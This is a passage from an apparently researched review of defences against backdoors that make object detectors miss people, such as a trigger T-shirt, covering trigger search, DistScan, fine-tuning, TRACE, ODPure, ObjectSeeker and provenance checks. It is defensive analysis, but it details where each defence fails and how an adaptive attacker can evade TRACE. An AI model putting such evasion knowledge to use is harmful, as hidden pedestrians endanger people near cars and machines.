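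ODSCAN, a 2024 method, narrows the search further by assuming that the trigger acts locally and turns one particular class into another. According to Wang and colleagues, it also restricts the trigger to a single-colour patch. They re-tested it on 216 models with backdoors that affect a whole scene, and it flagged none of them, even after they raised the number of search steps from 30 to 100.

That test was difficult for ODSCAN because the attacks violated its assumptions and some triggers had patterns such as chessboards. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. But ODSCAN's average AUROC was only 0.58 in another set of tests that included BadDet's disappearance attack.

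A garment breaks these assumptions too. Ma and colleagues point out that Django searches for a fixed polygon, whereas a shirt changes shape as its wearer moves and looks smaller from farther away. The bear shirt's trigger also combines colour and print, and the cover samples train the detector to ignore some near matches. A reconstructed trigger that matches the shirt's blue but not its bear print might therefore fail to hide anyone.

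Adversarial outfits hide people even from detectors that nobody has tampered with. A search that allows larger and more flexible patterns, such as ones the size of a shirt, may therefore find one that works on a clean model. Finding such a pattern would then not prove that the detector has a backdoor.

### Looking for a shift in ordinary predictions

DistScan, a method by Wang and colleagues, checks whether poisoning has changed the mix of classes that a model predicts on clean images, so it doesn't need to search for a trigger. It uses the candidate boxes from before non-maximum suppression removes duplicates.

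To use DistScan, the defender runs the model on at most about 800 clean images and collects every candidate detection with a confidence of at least 0.0005. The images are whole photographs for YOLOv5 and crops of single objects for Faster R-CNN, because Faster R-CNN's second stage learns from individual regions. DistScan then compares each class's share of the candidates with its share of the training annotations and flags the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

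The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the mix of predicted classes, Q is the mix in the training data and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) adds up p log(p/m) over all classes. Suppose people make up 40% of the training objects and everything else counts as one other class. If 38% of the predictions are people, the divergence is about 0.0002. If only 20% are people, it is about 0.024, more than a hundred times larger. Large shifts therefore stand out clearly, but small ones may be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

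For each combination of detector and dataset, Wang and colleagues tested 18 clean models and 18 with a backdoor that makes every object in the scene disappear:

| Detector and dataset | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 18 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

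These results are a little optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models. They also tested BadDet's attacks, including the one that hides people, and added YOLOv8 and DETR. The average AUROC in these new tests was 0.87, which is good but still means a fair number of mistakes.

The T-shirt backdoor would probably be harder to catch than BadDet's disappearance attack, which deletes far more "person" boxes and could easily make a detector predict fewer people in general. DistScan might still detect a change among low-confidence candidates that doesn't affect mAP, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on a worn trigger.

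DistScan takes little work because the defender runs it once per model and doesn't need the weights. It does need the model's unfiltered predictions and accurate figures for how often each class appears in the training data. A customer who supplied the training images can count the classes themselves, but someone who downloads a model may have to rely on its publisher, who could be the attacker.

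### Retraining a suspect model

Fine-tuning on clean images is an obvious way to try to remove a backdoor. A small calculation shows why it often leaves much of the backdoor intact. Suppose the detector's score for "person" is

s = a × (human shape) + b × (trigger shirt)

and the backdoor is a large negative b. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to b is

(confidence − target) × (trigger shirt)

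Training on clean images never changes b, the weight for the trigger shirt, because the shirt's value is zero in those images and so the slope for b is zero too. Real detectors don't store the shirt in a separate weight, so retraining weakens the backdoor somewhat. When Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet to recognise two new classes, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 79%.

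Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence against their own disappearance attack on traffic-sign detectors. In this attack, the attacker controls training. They fine-tuned each model on 50 or 100 clean images and repeated this ten times with different images. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes do little harm to accuracy. In most cases, the attack success rate stayed above 40%, compared with 84% to 98% before the defence.

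The small number of clean images may partly explain this, but CenterNet was retrained on thousands and its backdoor still worked in most frames. A defender who had images of the trigger shirt with correct boxes could do much better, because these images would directly contradict the backdoor. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right clothes.

Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, proposed a more selective repair for two-stage detectors. If the backdoor is mainly in one stage, the outputs of the two stages may conflict. For example, the first stage may propose the region around a person with high confidence, while the second classifies it as background. The method uses such conflicts to identify backdoored models and find the part to repair. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it needs only clean data and was the only repair method designed specifically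 for backdoors in object detectors.

Wang and colleagues re-tested the detection half of this method on Faster R-CNN. It caught 14 of 18 models with a disappearance backdoor on VOC and 10 of 18 on COCO, with no false alarms. It did worse on misclassification backdoors in COCO, where it wrongly flagged 12 of 18 clean models. These figures don't measure how well the repair works.

The T-shirt attack on Faster R-CNN might avoid such a conflict. When Ma and colleagues controlled training, they changed both the feature-extraction network that the two stages share and the way the first stage learns. If both stages classify the wearer as background, there is no conflict to detect. The method also can't help with one-stage detectors.

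### Checking each image with TRACE

TRACE, a method Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks incoming images for triggers. It requires only the detector's normal output, so it also works on a model running on someone else's server.

TRACE begins by faintly blending 30 unrelated background scenes into copies of the image. The detector's confidence in an ordinary object changes with the background, because detectors rely partly on context, but its confidence in a trigger that it mistakes for an object hardly changes. TRACE therefore treats unusually stable confidence as suspicious, except for objects such as stop signs, which look so uniform that detectors recognise them almost anywhere. This step can expose phantom objects but not hidden people, because a hidden person has no box with a confidence score to measure.

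To find hidden objects, TRACE makes another 50 copies of the image and pastes stop signs at different places in them. The detector recognises the signs nearly everywhere in a clean image, but its confidence in a sign drops sharply close to a trigger that hides objects. When a sign completely covers the trigger, the detector recognises the sign again, and the hidden object may reappear. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Island Effect", because an area of low confidence surrounds a spot with high confidence.

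TRACE then combines the results into one score:

σ(variation as the stop signs move) − σ(variation as the background changes)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps each value to a number between 0 and 1. An image counts as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold.

The table gives the AUROC for backdoors that make objects disappear. The trigger in the last column is a combination of ordinary objects instead of an added pattern:

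| Detector and dataset | Patch hides people | Patch hides any object | Ordinary objects as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| DETR, COCO | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.756 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.750 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.767 |
| DETR, VOC | 0.831 | 0.820 | 0.767 |

This is much better than the classifier defences, but TRACE did worst with natural triggers, the kind most like a shop-bought shirt. The tests also covered only strong backdoors. *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* (2025) says the researchers ensured that every attack had a success rate above 90%.

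An AUROC of 0.88 can still mean many false alarms. If the scores for clean and triggered images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 65% of triggered images, and one with a 1% rate would catch about 25%. Even at the 1% rate, a camera that checked one frame per second would raise 864 false alarms a day. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would remove some of these alarms, but not those caused by something that stays in view.

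TRACE also requires a lot of computation. It runs the detector on 80 altered copies of each image, which adds 2,400 runs per second for a camera that records 30 frames per second. Checking only one frame per second would still almost quadruple the normal workload.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the model to evade it. For the backdoor that hides people, they varied how much weight the training gave to evasion:

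| Weight on evasion | AUROC of TRACE | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.851 | 89% |
| 0.00005 | 0.794 | 84% |
| 0.0001 | 0.576 | 75% |
| 0.0005 | 0.594 | 58% |

They consider TRACE robust because evading it makes the attack much less successful. I am less reassured, because at a weight of 0.0001, TRACE was only slightly better than guessing and the trigger still worked three times out of four. An intruder might find that too unreliable, but a car that misses a pedestrian that often is dangerous.

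The experiments didn't include a trigger worn by a person on camera. TRACE might still detect the bear shirt, because a stop sign placed over the bear would hide half of the trigger, and the detector might then find the wearer. The sign would need to be large enough to cover the print when the wearer is close to the camera. The drop in confidence around the trigger might be weaker than with a patch, because the detectors in the T-shirt study still found other objects near the wearer.

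### Cleaning each image with ODPure

A warning from TRACE doesn't show the operator where the hidden person is. ODPure, a September 2026 method by Zeng and colleagues, is designed to make the person visible to the detector again.

ODPure creates 45 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, at three strengths. An image-generation model then restores the lost detail in each copy. The model should be able to rebuild familiar things such as people and cars, but is less likely to rebuild an odd pattern. ODPure runs the detector on all 45 restored copies and groups boxes of the same class that overlap closely. If about ten boxes overlap this way, it keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

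This rule helps against cloaking because the trigger only has to fail in some of the copies. If the detector finds the hidden person in roughly ten of the 45, the rule restores their box.

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on backdoors that hide people, with three digital triggers. The table gives the ASR before and after the defence:

| Detector and dataset | Chessboard | Poké Ball sticker | White patch |
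|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 96.5% → 20.8% | 98.5% → 35.1% | 71.1% → 44.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.3% → 18.9% | 57.7% → 17.8% | 49.9% → 24.4% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 81.7% → 28.0% | 76.1% → 21.3% | 86.6% → 38.5% |

ODPure recovered most of the people hidden by the chessboard trigger, and mAP stayed within about two points of the clean models' scores or rose above them. It was less effective against the white patch, which has no fine detail for the damage to destroy. ODPure reduces the white patch's ASR by more than 60% according to the main text, but by only 38% to 56% in the detailed results for disappearance.

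Like the white patch, the bear shirt's large blue area would survive a lot of blur. The restoration model would probably also rebuild the shirt, since shirts are ordinary objects. But the damage might spoil the bear, which the backdoor also needs. The Poké Ball doesn't settle whether the defense would work against the shirt, because Zeng and colleagues pasted it into the images instead of filming it, though they describe it as a physical-world trigger.

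ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a single graphics card, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take seven and a half minutes. Testing all 11,800 frames of the T-shirt videos would take about two days. Zeng and colleagues suggest using ODPure for offline audits and expect faster image-generation models to reduce the delay.

A simpler version might be enough in some cases. With only one kind of blur at one strength, followed by restoration, 30.0% of people stayed hidden from YOLOv5 on COCO, compared with 25.4% for the full method. The gap was larger on VOC, where the simpler version left 37.4% hidden and the full method 20.8%. Restoration was essential, since without it the attack success rate on COCO remained at 94.5%, even with all 45 copies.

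Compressing the image is much faster but not a good substitute. Dunnett and colleagues tested JPEG compression with FCOS and DINO, and no setting greatly reduced their attack's success rate without significantly damaging normal accuracy.

### Masking part of the image

ObjectSeeker (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2023) provides a mathematical guarantee, in some cases, that a trigger cannot hide a person. It runs the detector on many copies of an image, each with a different part masked. If one mask covers the whole trigger but leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can find them in that copy. The guarantee holds for any trigger pattern, provided that the trigger fits the method's assumptions and the detector recognises the person from what remains.

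Ma and colleagues say ObjectSeeker was designed specifically to counter cloaking, but consider it too computationally demanding for real-time uses such as self-driving cars. It has to run the detector again on each masked copy of the image. They also say it works mainly against digital triggers and becomes ineffective when several people wear the trigger shirt.

A shirt is awkward to mask because it covers much of the person. A mask that hides the whole shirt may leave little more than a head and legs visible. Hiding only the bear might stop the backdoor, but the guarantee wouldn't cover that case.

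The objection about several wearers seems too strong in practice, because each bear shirt hides only its own wearer. The guarantee can fail when one mask can't cover two shirts in different parts of the image, but one masked copy might still reveal the first person and another copy the second, so ObjectSeeker could report both. This would be harder in a crowd, where the masks that cover one shirt might also hide the people nearby.

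### Records, second annotators and other sensors

Some useful checks don't depend on how a backdoor looks inside a model. A customer can record who supplied each image, who annotated it and where any pretrained weights came from. These records don't reveal an attack by themselves, but if an audit finds suspicious omissions, they can show whether the omissions all came from one supplier. If they did, the customer can remove that supplier's images and retrain from weights they trust.

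*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a related check, proposed by Dumford and colleagues, that regularly computes a hash of the model file. A hash is a short code that changes when the file changes. The check would reveal whether someone had swapped the detector for a backdoored one after installation, and it takes very little computation. It can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the customer computed the first hash.

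A second annotator who works for a different company and can't see the original boxes could find the people an attacker left unlabelled. The customer should then put pictures of the missed people side by side, because several people wearing the same blue shirt would be hard to overlook.

If the annotator checks only a sample, it could still miss an attack that uses as few images as *TransCAB* does. It would also need to see the images at the size the detector uses, and it wouldn't notice an attack whose labels are correct.

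The operator can also run a second detector from a different source on the same video. A backdoor in one detector should not affect the other, unless they share poisoned images or pretrained weights. The operator would look for people whom one detector finds for several seconds while the other keeps missing them. Detectors often disagree about small or partly hidden people, so this would cause some false alarms. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger and roughly doubles the computation, far less than TRACE, which needs 80 extra runs per image.

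Using two detectors wouldn't help against the backdoored camera network that Zhu and colleagues built, because both would receive an image with the person already removed. A separate sensor, such as LiDAR or a thermal camera, could help because a printed bear would have little effect on it.

These sensors often rely on trained detectors too, which attackers can also target. Ma and colleagues cite earlier attacks that hide objects from LiDAR detectors and backdoors in infrared ones. To hide from both a camera and a LiDAR system, an attacker would generally have to plant a backdoor in each and carry triggers that work on both. Using two sensors gives less protection if a single network combines their signals, because one poisoned dataset could then train it to miss the person in both.

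For a machine that must stop when someone comes near, the second system may not need to recognise people. A laser scanner that stops the machine whenever anything enters its path would stop it for a person in the bear shirt, but also for boxes and trolleys. That may be acceptable in a factory but is much less so for a car in traffic.
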